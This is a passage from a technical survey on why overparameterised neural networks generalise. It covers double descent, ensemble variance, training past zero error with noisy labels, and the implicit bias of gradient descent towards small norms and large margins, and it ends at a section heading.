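Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They propose that widening a network can raise test error only when this number is close to the size of the training set. Because this number also depends on the labels and the length of training, longer training can produce a peak in test error even at a fixed width. Enlarging the training set can also move the peak towards a given width, which is why four times as much data gave no improvement at some widths on CIFAR-10. The proposal is still informal, since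 they have no principled way to decide what counts as nearly zero.

### Why some data produce a peak and others don't

At the threshold, a network is just large enough to fit the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues' intuition is that it can then fit the data perfectly in effectively only one way, and that fitting even a few wrong labels ruins its predictions on other images. A much wider network can fit the data perfectly in many ways, some of which fit the wrong labels with little effect on predictions for other images.

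For a linear model one can calculate the size of the effect. Suppose it has p independent Gaussian features of unit variance and n training examples, and the targets contain noise of variance σ². If p is larger than n + 1, many weight settings fit perfectly. For the one with the smallest weights, the noise adds

σ²·n / (p − n − 1)

to the expected squared error on new examples. If p is below n − 1, the best fit isn't perfect and the noise adds σ²·p / (n − p − 1). With 1,000 examples, this comes to 9.1σ² at 900 features, 10.1σ² at 1,100 and only 0.11σ² at 10,000. The added error is proportional to the noise, which is why label noise sharpens the peak.

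True labels can have the same effect if they follow a pattern that the model can't express. Belkin and colleagues saw this in networks with a random, fixed first layer, which are linear in the weights that training adjusts. With 10,000 MNIST images and 10,000 features, the fitted network had no predictive ability. Accuracy rose sharply as they added features.

This may also be why Spigler and colleagues found a peak without label noise. With only 10 numbers per image, some 4s probably look much like 9s, so some true labels behave like noise. Clean MNIST images at 100 pixels are much less ambiguous, which would help to explain the smooth curve that Neyshabur and colleagues found.

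Low noise can't be the whole explanation, because the curves in the 2014 experiments kept falling even with 5% label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues did find a peak at 5%, but they used residual networks and data augmentation. The 2014 experiments may have missed the peak. Belkin and colleagues warn that it covers a narrow range of sizes, so an experiment that tests few widths can easily skip over it. The optimiser matters too, since Nakkiran and colleagues list a peak on clean CIFAR-10 when the same convolutional networks were trained with Adam instead of SGD.

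Later work also finds that the peak is not universal, and that the fall in error beyond the threshold is more consistent. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that larger networks had lower test error throughout, but that error peaked at the threshold only in some settings. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance because early stopping usually removes it.

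### Less variation between random starts

The main explanation for that fall is that wide networks depend less on their random starting weights. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, developed this into a quantitative theory. Let f be the output of one trained network and f̄ the average output over many random starts. For squared error,

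average error of f = error of f̄ + average of (f − f̄)².

The last term is the variance, so reducing it improves a typical single network even if f̄ stays the same. Geiger and colleagues argue that the extra error in classification is also proportional to the variance, because a difference between f and f̄ shifts the decision boundary slightly, and near a good boundary the extra error from a small shift grows with the square of the shift.

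In a very wide network, the random influences of the h units in each layer largely average out, so f typically differs from f̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√h. The extra error is then proportional to 1/h, so doubling the width should eventually halve it.

Close to the threshold, the variance is very large. A network that can only just separate the classes does so with small margins, but the hinge loss is zero only if every score is on the correct side by at least 1. Training therefore has to scale up the whole output. Geiger and colleagues predicted that the size of the output would grow like 1/(N − N*) as the number of weights N approaches the threshold N*, and their MNIST measurements agree. These large outputs make the decision boundary vary strongly between initialisations, which produces the peak in test error.

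One test of the theory averaged the outputs of 20 networks with different random initial weights, which removes most of the variance. On the odd-or-even MNIST task, the test error of single networks fell slowly with width, towards an estimated 5.4% at infinite width. Beyond the threshold, the test error of the averaged outputs barely changed with width.

The CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and was trained without momentum, weight decay or augmentation. The paper doesn't mention batch normalisation. The threshold was 24 to 28 channels per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels classified 67% to 72% of the test images correctly, and the widest, with up to 2,048 channels, about 77.5%. Averaging 20 networks of 40 to 64 channels gave 80.5% to 80.7%, better than any single network, and averaging wider ones did not improve on this. Lower variance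 can therefore account for the whole gain from width in this experiment.

*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) also reports that variance falls with width, whether the network learns new features or its weights barely move, and that averaging 20 networks helps in both cases. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), most of the double-descent shape on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional counterpart of MNIST, comes from variance, while the error of the average prediction hardly changes with width. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a vote among five residual networks helped most near the threshold, but each network was trained with its own set of wrong labels, so the vote averaged out label noise as well as differences between initialisations.

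Belkin and colleagues instead attribute the gain from width to larger networks being able to fit the same data with smoother functions. They illustrate this with 10 points on a line and networks with a random, fixed first layer of ReLU units. With 40 units, the perfect fit is jagged and its output weights have a (rescaled) norm of about 695. With 4,000 units, the fit looks smoother and the norm is about 159. Wilson similarly argues that, beyond the threshold, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be easier to compress, which tightens the guarantees based on compressed size.

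The averaging experiments don't rule this out, because the average of many jagged functions is also smoother than any one of them. Belkin and colleagues note that for kernel machines, which are closely related to very wide networks, averaging random functions that fit the data gives exactly the same answer as choosing the function with the smallest norm. Lower variance explains why single networks get closer to their average as they widen, but not why the averaged CIFAR-10 networks are right about 80% of the time.

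### Redundant neurons

The averaging may also happen inside a single wide network. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, studied wide convolutional networks with residual or similar skip connections, and measured how well random subsets of the units in the last hidden layer classified images on their own.

If the layer was wider than zero training error required, any random subset of its units above that minimum width could also fit the training set perfectly. The subset's test error was similar to that of a complete network of the same width, and fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of units. Doimo concludes that the units split into groups that carry the same information plus independent noise. Using more groups averages out the noise, much as an ensemble does.

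But Doimo found redundant units only in networks that were regularised and had reached zero training error. In the 2014 experiments, test error fell with width without explicit regularisation. If small plain networks also develop redundant units only when regularised, redundancy can't be why width helped in those experiments.

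## What happens when training continues after the data are fitted

When a network first classifies every training image correctly, its cross-entropy loss is still above zero, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. On data without deliberately wrong labels, test error then usually levels off or falls slightly, while the average loss on test images often rises.

### Test loss and test error

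Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), using SGD with momentum, a constant step size and cross-entropy loss. They describe the training as unregularised.

| Epoch | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
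| Validation error | 12.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Norm of the weights | 13.6 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. Nearly all of the fall in error came by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. The later drop from 9.1% to 8.9% is 20 images in 10,000, too few to distinguish from chance in a single run. The network is about nine percentage points more accurate than the plain Inception, so it may have used batch normalisation or augmentation, which makes it weak evidence about plain networks.

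Larger scores can raise the test loss without changing any prediction. Suppose there are two classes and two test images. The right class leads by 2 points on the first image, and the wrong class leads by 1 point on the second. The losses are ln(1 + e⁻²) and ln(1 + e), respectively. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the scores by the same factor.

| Factor | Loss, correct image | Loss, misclassified image | Average loss | Accuracy |
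|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.13 | 1.07 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 5.01 | 2.50 | 50% |

As the factor increases from 1, the loss on the correctly classified image can fall by at most 0.13, but the loss on the misclassified image grows without limit. The average loss is lowest at a factor of about 0.42. Stopping there would minimise the test loss without making the classifier any more accurate.

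For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction settles on the classifier with the largest margin. If that classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss must eventually grow at least logarithmically. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this pattern. If the misclassified images accounted for all of the validation loss at epoch 4,000, the average loss on each would be 1.18/0.089, or about 13. At epoch 50 it was at most 4. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop.

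Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, saw the same difference between test loss and test error in a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent and batch normalisation, without augmentation or weight decay. Training error reached zero after roughly 1,800 epochs. The test loss passed its minimum and rose slightly, but the test error did not rise.

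In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio and colleagues attribute the error's stability to the data having few examples near the decision boundary. With so few, a small change in the network's output alters the loss on many images but changes few predictions.

They also tested the effect of randomly perturbing the weights. Once the training error was zero, they added random noise to every layer every 100 epochs, with a standard deviation a quarter of that of the layer's weights. Gradient descent brought the training loss back down each time, but the test loss kept rising. Some changes to the weights do not affect the outputs on the training images, so gradient descent does not undo them, and they accumulate. Networks with similar weights that all fit the training data perfectly can therefore differ in how well they generalise, and continuing ordinary training does much less harm than repeatedly adding random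 noise.

### Runs in which accuracy falls

Test accuracy can also fall as training continues. Poggio and colleagues trained a network with 188,810 weights on 2,000 CIFAR images, about 94 weights per image, using square loss. The test error rose late in the run, although they mention no label noise. This run differed from the one above in both the loss and the size of the training set, so the cause is unclear.

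In their theory, square loss is the riskier case. With cross-entropy, the training loss keeps decreasing slowly as the weights grow, and they argue that this leads towards large margins from any starting point. With square loss, the training loss reaches a flat minimum, and the weights stop at the first point they reach on it, which depends on their initial values.

Early stopping would also have helped in Zhang and colleagues' unregularised ImageNet run and in Spigler and colleagues' networks that were barely large enough to fit the data. So although late overfitting was absent on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, it can occur with small training sets, harder tasks or networks near the interpolation threshold.

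### Deep networks that memorise random labels

Wrong labels are a harder test of continued training, because a network can't learn anything useful by fitting them. Early stopping is a standard remedy, because networks are thought to learn the shared pattern first and memorise the wrong labels later. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that early stopping hardly helps large, deep networks.

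Their training set had 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave each automobile one of the two labels at random, fixed for the whole run. They tracked the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of training automobiles whose labels the network still predicted incorrectly. When that share reaches zero, the network has memorised all the random labels.

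They compared six designs:

- a convolutional network with fixed random filters, in which only the output layer learns;
- a shallow convolutional network with the same structure, in which the filters learn too;
- convolutional networks with four and six layers;
- two residual networks, one of them wide.

Each design had versions with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image. Every design except the fixed-filter network was trained for 1,500 epochs on square loss, using SGD with momentum and a constant step size, with no augmentation or weight decay. The results are averages over about 30 random starts, all on the same 7,000 images.

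In the fixed-filter network and the smaller or shallower networks, the error on cats and dogs fell at first, then rose as the network memorised the automobiles. In the larger, deeper networks, the error barely rose and was lowest after the network had fitted every random label.

Automobiles look different from cats and dogs, so a network might memorise their labels without affecting how it classifies cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with 1,400 randomly labelled images of cats and dogs instead. About half of those labels are correct by chance, so roughly 10% of the training set is mislabelled. With 10 or 100 weights per image, the deeper networks still reached their lowest average test error after memorising every random label. Some then got visibly worse, but by less than the shallow and fixed-filter networks did.

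The pattern also held when the training procedure changed. The gap between the final and the lowest test error was still smaller for large deep networks with a halved step size, with larger batches, without momentum, or with Adam. When training used cross-entropy loss with random crops and flips, test error plateaued for up to 2,000 epochs while the training loss kept falling. In a residual network, test error plateaued even when 80% of the training images had random labels, although the level of the plateau varied a great deal.

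These results can't separate the effect of depth from that of normalisation, because they include no large, deep network without normalisation layers. The four- and six-layer networks used batch normalisation after every convolution and layer normalisation (which rescales the values within each image) before the output. The residual networks also used batch normalisation. The only fully trained network without normalisation layers was the shallow one, and it got worse. Normalisation can't be sufficient, though, because the smallest deep networks had it as well.

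Normalisation may matter here. *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (Ergen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2021) found that gradient descent on batch-normalised networks has its own regularising effect, because it more aggressively learns the directions in which the training data vary most. The paper's analysis includes weight decay, so it doesn't describe these experiments exactly.

The runs also ended with zero training error but not zero training loss. After 1,500 epochs the square loss was still positive and falling slowly, so the test error might still change before the scores match their targets exactly.

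### When interpolation beats early stopping

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then looked for a case where they could prove that training to zero loss is best. They used a kernel predictor, which scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Training adjusts only the weights, while the measure of similarity, called the kernel, stays fixed.

The inputs are n random points on a sphere in d dimensions. For most of them, the label depends on which side of a hidden plane the point lies. The rest, a share ε, have labels drawn by coin flip. When n and d are both large, the matrix of similarities between training examples behaves like

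K = μ₁²·C + μ⋆²·I,

where C contains the ordinary inner products of the inputs, divided by d, and I is the identity matrix. The linear component μ₁²·C carries information from one example to others, so it can learn the hidden plane. The component μ⋆²·I collects the kernel's higher-order terms. It makes each training example more similar to itself and to nothing else, which lets the predictor fit a single random label with almost no effect on new inputs.

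What matters is the ratio b = μ⋆²/μ₁². Training learns each direction in the data at its own speed, depending on how strongly the inputs vary along it. Call that strength s. For predictions on new inputs, the contribution of a direction after training time τ is proportional to

s·(1 − e^(−τ(s+b))) / (s + b),

which approaches s/(s + b) at zero training loss. Adding weight decay of relative strength ℓ would change the limit to s/(s + b + ℓ). The higher-order component therefore has the same effect on new predictions as weight decay, even though the predictor fits every training label exactly.

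The best ratio depends only on the share of random labels:

b_c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

With 10% random labels it is 0.94, and with 20% it is 1.45. There are three regimes:

- If b is below b_c, the linear component has to do too much of the memorising. Test error falls and then rises, so it pays to stop early.
- If b is above b_c, test error falls all the way to interpolation, but the built-in penalty is too strong and the final error is higher than it could be.
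- If b equals b_c, test error also falls all the way, and the final predictor beats every kernel in the family at every earlier stopping time.

Early stopping can't match the test error of the best kernel because it weakens the directions in different proportions. When b is too small, weight decay with a penalty of b_c − b matches it, although the training loss then stays above zero. The boundary between the regimes doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension or the starting weights.

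Even where early stopping helps, the gain may be small. For a kernel with b of about 1.9, it starts to help when more than 26% of the labels are random, and the gains Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mark on their map of the results are 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

In an experiment with a standard kernel on 3,072 real images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, the test error rose clearly near the end of training for some kernel widths and hardly at all for others. The kernels that gained least from early stopping were not always the most accurate.

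Analysis of the model proves that early stopping isn't always worthwhile when label noise is heavy. The model doesn't explain the deep networks, because its features are fixed. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training might produce features with a similar balance.

### When early stopping wins

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed networks that do learn features and came to the opposite conclusion. Their network has one layer of m hidden units and trains on square loss without a penalty. The inputs are random, and the target depends on a single hidden direction plus noise. In their main example there are about three weights per training example, and the output weights start small. Training goes through three phases:

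1. The network finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, with almost no gap between them.
2. For a long time, training error falls slowly while test error stays roughly constant. The output weights grow.
3. After a time proportional to m, the network begins to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero and test error rises.

By the end of training, the test error matches that of a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning", because the network loses the advantage it gained by finding the hidden direction. The best time to stop is therefore before this last phase. The phase starts later in wider networks, so a wide network can seem not to overfit if a run of fixed length ends before the phase begins.

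They use a method from statistical physics and replace the network's errors with random Gaussian functions of the same mean and covariance. They report that this calculation describes real two-layer networks well, and they prove two simpler results that support it.

The two analyses don't contradict each other. A kernel predictor has no learned features to lose, and the shallow network in the CIFAR-10 experiment did get worse, as Montanari and Urbani's theory would suggest. Neither theory covers deep networks that learn features. The delayed last phase is a reason for caution about the large networks in that experiment, because they still had some training loss left to remove, although they had already fitted all the random labels without getting much worse.

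### Double descent over training time

Test error can also fall, rise and then fall again within one run. Nakkiran and colleagues, and separately Heckel and Yilmaz, studied this "epoch-wise double descent". Nakkiran and colleagues propose that test error peaks when training can only just fit the data. If so, a large network can pass through that point during a run and recover afterwards. A network that ends the run near it gets worse without recovering, so stopping early would give a lower test error.

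A linear model shows how this can happen when training learns some directions in the data much faster than others. If a direction has signal strength θ², eventually absorbs noise of variance v, and learns at speed r, it adds

θ²·e^(−2rt) + v·(1 − e^(−rt))²

to the test error at time t. The first term is the signal not yet learned and the second is the noise already fitted. Suppose a fast direction has r = 1, θ² = 1 and v = 1, and a slow one has r = 0.01, θ² = 1 and v = 0.1. The total error starts at 2.0 and falls to 1.49 at t = 0.7. It climbs to 1.89 by t = 5, as the fast direction fits its noise, and ends at 1.10 once the slow direction has learned its signal. Stopping at the first minimum would miss the larger improvement later.

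In the run by Soudry and colleagues, validation error rose from 10.4% to 11.1% between epochs 100 and 200 and then fell to 9.1%. This rise and fall could be a small case of the same effect, but six readings from a single run with a constant step size could also vary that much by chance.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Comparing the final network with earlier stages of its training doesn't show how far it is from the best possible one. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, credits Mallinar and colleagues (2022) with a classification that addresses this. It uses excess error, the gap between a predictor's error and the lowest error any predictor could achieve, to classify predictors that fit noisy training data perfectly.

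- Overfitting is benign if the excess error shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.
- It is tempered if the excess error settles at a fixed level above zero. A nearest-neighbour rule is the standard example: if a tenth of the training labels are wrong, it copies a wrong label about a tenth of the time, however many examples it has.
- It is catastrophic if the predictor fails completely. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, place the peak of double descent here.

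Nikolaou compared several methods on an artificial task with 4,096 noisy examples. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour rule both fitted almost every training label, but the forest had an excess error of 0.5 percentage points and the nearest-neighbour rule 12.5. Nikolaou proves that all perfect fits store the same amount of label noise, and that the difference in error depends on how much of that noise affects predictions on new inputs. The identity component in the kernel model similarly stores random labels with almost no effect on predictions for other inputs.

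This scheme applies only loosely to MNIST and CIFAR-10, because they have a fixed size and few wrong labels. On MNIST with true labels, overfitting looks close to benign, since a small plain convolutional network that fits all the training digits classifies over 99% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, training past a perfect fit reduces accuracy little or not at all in most of these runs. The plain networks still misclassify 18% to 50% of the test images, but much of that error may come from the architecture or too little data rather than from fitting noise.

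The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels seem to show tempered overfitting, since their test error rose even while the true class was still by far the most common label. With completely random labels, no method could do better than guessing, so the networks' 90% error isn't catastrophic overfitting. Belkin and colleagues' random-feature model is a clearer catastrophic case, because it had no predictive ability at the interpolation threshold.

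The deep networks that memorised random automobile labels are harder to classify. Their final error was close to the lowest reached during training, but that minimum may be well above the best possible error. In the kernel model with b above b_c, for example, the perfect fit has a lower error than every earlier stage of training, but another kernel could do better.

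## What theory says about the fit that gradient descent finds

Gradient descent can reach only some of the perfect fits that a model allows. For linear models, researchers have proved exactly which one it reaches. The theorems for neural networks are weaker, so researchers have also measured whether quantities in those theorems, such as the size of the weights, predict test accuracy.

### The smallest weights in linear regression

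A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and y the vector of targets. If there are more weights than training examples, and no training input is a linear combination of the others, then infinitely many weight vectors w satisfy Xw = y and so have zero square loss on the training set.

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every training input to the weights, in proportion to the current error on that example. If the weights start at zero, they always have the form w = Xᵀα, where α lists one coefficient per training example. Substituting this into Xw = y gives

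XXᵀα = y,

which has exactly one solution. So only one of the perfect fits is within reach.

The fit that gradient descent finds is also the one with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. Any other perfect fit can be written as w + v, where v is nonzero and Xv = 0. Since w = Xᵀα is a combination of training inputs, w·v = αᵀXv = 0. So v is at right angles to w, and ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖². Momentum and random batches don't change the result, because the steps are still combinations of training inputs.

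For example, take a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 5. The perfect fits are the solutions of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Every gradient descent step is a multiple of (1, 2), so weights that start at zero stop at (1, 2), which has norm 2.2. If the weights start at (5, 0), the error is already zero, so they stay there, with norm 5. If they start at (0, 5), the model predicts 10, and gradient descent moves them back along the same direction to (−1, 3). In all three cases it finds the perfect fit closest to the starting point, but only the start at zero leads to the fit with the smallest norm.

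The starting weights can strongly affect predictions on new inputs. The input (2, −1) is at right angles to the training input, so the training example gives no information about the correct output there. The weights (1, 2) give a prediction of 0 for this input, while (5, 0) gives 10, which comes entirely from the starting weights.

### Minimum-norm fits on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues tested minimum-norm fits on real images with kernel regression, which is linear regression on a long list of features. The features never have to be written out, because the equation for α uses only inner products between examples. Replacing XXᵀ with a table K of similarities between training images gives Kα = y, which can be solved directly, without gradient descent. For MNIST, the table takes 30 gigabytes, and a 24-core workstation solved the system in under three minutes.

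| Dataset | Features | Penalty on the norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No preprocessing | No | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Wavelet transform | No | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian kernel on pixels | No | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32,000 random convolutional filters | No | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32,000 random convolutional filters | Yes | 15% |

A penalty didn't improve either MNIST result. On CIFAR-10, where none of the results used data augmentation, the unpenalised fits roughly match the plain fully connected networks (48% and 49% test error) and the plain Inception (18%).

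Among fits that use the same features, a small norm helps distinguish good ones from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a perfect fit to the training data has a much larger norm than the minimum if it must also match random labels on the test images.

The norm can't explain why some features work better than others. Zhang and colleagues call the minimum-norm idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story". Both unpenalised CIFAR-10 fits have the smallest possible norm for their features, yet their errors differ by 29 percentage points. On MNIST, the wavelet transform halved the error but raised the norm of the fit from about 220 to 390.

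### The largest margin in linear classification

With cross-entropy loss the weights never settle, so there is no smallest perfect fit to find. The theorem that Soudry and colleagues proved for data that a linear rule can separate describes their direction instead. For two classes, any starting point and any small enough constant step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that puts every training example on its correct side with a score of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. This is the direction with the largest margin, the one that a support vector machine computes.

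Gradient descent leads to the largest margin because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so after long training almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the lowest scores, which are closest to the boundary. Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for several classes. Losses that fall more slowly, like a power of the score, don't lead to the largest margin.

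The starting point no longer matters in the limit, but gradient descent approaches the limit slowly. For example, suppose the input is again (1, 2), now labelled as the positive class, and training starts from (5, 0) with two-class cross-entropy and a step size of 1. The direction with the largest margin is (1, 2), and its margin is 2.24.

| Steps | Weights | Training loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
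| 0 | (5, 0) | 0.0067 | 1.00 |
| 4,400 | (6, 2) | 0.000045 | 1.58 |
| 650,000 | (7, 4) | 0.0000003 | 1.86 |
| 97 million | (8, 6) | 0.000000002 | 2.00 |

The first component of the weights still includes its initial 5, which becomes unimportant only as the rest grows. Each further addition of (1, 2) takes about 150 times as many steps as the previous one. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in general, the gap to the largest margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/ln t. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of steps, while halving the loss requires only about doubling it.

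Zhao describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. Training for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 100 takes two million steps, and even a linear classifier could still be far from its limiting direction after that many. The theorem gives a reason why accuracy might keep improving after the training error reaches zero, but it doesn't show that real runs end at the largest margin.

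### Margins in ReLU networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many networks with more than one layer. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its outputs by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks qualify if they have no biases or normalisation layers, and L is then the number of layers. Because scaling up the weights changes no prediction, Lyu and Li divide the scale out:

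normalised margin = (smallest lead of the correct class over all training examples) / ‖θ‖^L,

where θ contains all the weights.

Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. As the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit and the smoothed margin converges to the normalised margin. To prove this, they split each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it, and show that any turning increases the smoothed margin.

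They also show that any direction the weights settle on is a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² such that the correct class leads by at least 1 on every training example,

which is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. For a linear model every stationary point is the best solution. For a deep network it may be only a local optimum, or not even that, and Lyu and Li say it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent misses the largest margin.

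The theorem also covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li's version for ordinary steps requires smooth activation functions. The theorem assumes that training reaches zero error, and it doesn't guarantee that the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li describe a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction keeps circling.

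The theorem does not cover test error either. It also applies to random labels, so a network with 90% test error on CIFAR-10 can end at a stationary point of the margin problem. If margins explain generalisation, it must be because true labels allow larger margins than random ones.

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, with and without biases. With SGD at a constant step size, the normalised margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than standard floating-point numbers can represent, and the margin rose to about 0.0012. Training at a constant step size had therefore stopped well short of the margin the network could reach. The larger margins made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the images.

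The kind of margin depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves a similar theorem for steepest descent, a family of methods that differ in the norm they use to measure the length of a step. Each method tends towards a stationary point for the margin measured with its own norm. Lyu and Li's result for gradient flow is the case where that norm is Euclidean.

### Matrix factorisation

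The minimum-norm and maximum-margin theorems both involve the Euclidean norm of the weights. In 2014 Neyshabur and colleagues compared wide networks to matrix factorisation, where preferring small weights amounts to preferring simple matrices. Later work used this analogy to test whether norms can describe what gradient descent does in deeper models.

The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The known entries serve as training data and the missing ones as test data. If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, starting from zero, the missing ones never receive a gradient and stay at zero. Gradient descent can instead adjust two factors whose product is the matrix, W = W₂W₁, which is the same as training a network with two linear layers. The factors can be large enough for W to be any matrix, so the set of possible solutions hasn't changed. But each weight now affects many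 entries, and gradient descent from a small starting point tends to produce matrices of low rank, in which every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. If the true matrix has low rank, this fills in the missing entries correctly.

Here, the fit that the optimiser finds clearly depends on the architecture. The optimiser, the data and the set of functions the models can represent are the same, but the test results differ because the weights are arranged differently.

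As Razin and Cohen (2020) recount in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on the factors finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. In simple cases a small nuclear norm and a low rank go together. Suppose the known entries of a 2×2 matrix are all 1 and the top-left entry x is missing:

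[ x 1 ]
[ 1 1 ]

Setting x = 1 gives both the smallest nuclear norm, 2, and the lowest rank, 1.

Razin and Cohen changed the bottom-right entry to 0, which brings the two into conflict:

[ x 1 ]
[ 1 0 ]

The nuclear norm is now √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0. The rank is always 2, but a large x brings the matrix closer to rank 1. At x = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1.

The direction gradient descent takes depends on the sign of the determinant, which is the product of the entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen show that under gradient flow, with suitably balanced starting layers, the determinant of W never changes sign. A perfect fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive, so x times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two. As training pushes that product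 towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0, x has to grow without limit. For example, when the bottom-right entry is 0.01 and the other two are 1, x must be above 100.

Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the matrix approaches rank 1. With common random starting weights, this happens half the time. Razin and Cohen observed it in experiments with small step sizes and small starting weights, most strongly with three or more layers.

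The example depends on the entry being exactly zero. If the entry is a small number ε instead, x stays finite, although it can still be far larger than in a minimum-norm solution. The task has no correct answer for x, so the example shows which solution gradient descent reaches, but not whether that solution generalises.

Razin and Cohen suggest that rank may describe the fit better than any norm does. They found a similar tendency towards low rank when they factorised arrays with more than two dimensions, which corresponds to training a certain kind of non-linear network, though not a ReLU network. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) had already suggested that no simple norm would describe the fit, and argued for studying the weights' whole path during training.

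### A single ReLU unit

The path matters even for one ReLU unit trained on square loss. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, give an example with three training examples and no bias:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. The third example only requires γ(w₂ + w₃) to be zero or negative, because the ReLU then outputs 0. The perfect fits are therefore the same for any positive γ, namely (5, −1, s) with s no greater than 1. The smallest of these fits has s = 0.

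Vardi and Shamir proved that gradient flow from zero ends at a different s for each γ they analysed: about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5. Early in training, the ReLU is active on the third example, and the error there pushes w₃ below zero. The ReLU then switches off, so the third example stops contributing to the gradient and w₃ stops changing. The final weights therefore depend partly on the order in which training fitted the examples.

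If gradient descent minimised some fixed penalty with a single best solution, it would reach the same s every time, since the available fits are the same. Vardi and Shamir prove more generally that if gradient flow minimises some function of the weights among perfect fits, whatever the data, that function must be constant except at zero, and so can't rank one fit above another.

The solution that gradient flow reaches can still be described approximately, since its norm is at most twice the smallest possible norm. For many purposes this is nearly as good as an exact description, because standard guarantees need only a reasonably small norm. For a network with one hidden ReLU unit followed by an output weight, a function of the weights can capture only gradient flow's tendency to keep the two layers balanced in size, which does little to explain generalisation.

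These results concern square loss, so they don't contradict Lyu and Li's theorem, which concerns cross-entropy and similar losses and doesn't show that training reaches the best solution. But the results make it unlikely that a single simple penalty explains what gradient descent does in all plain networks. A description may have to involve the data or the training path as well as the final weights.

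### When a minimum-norm fit can absorb noise

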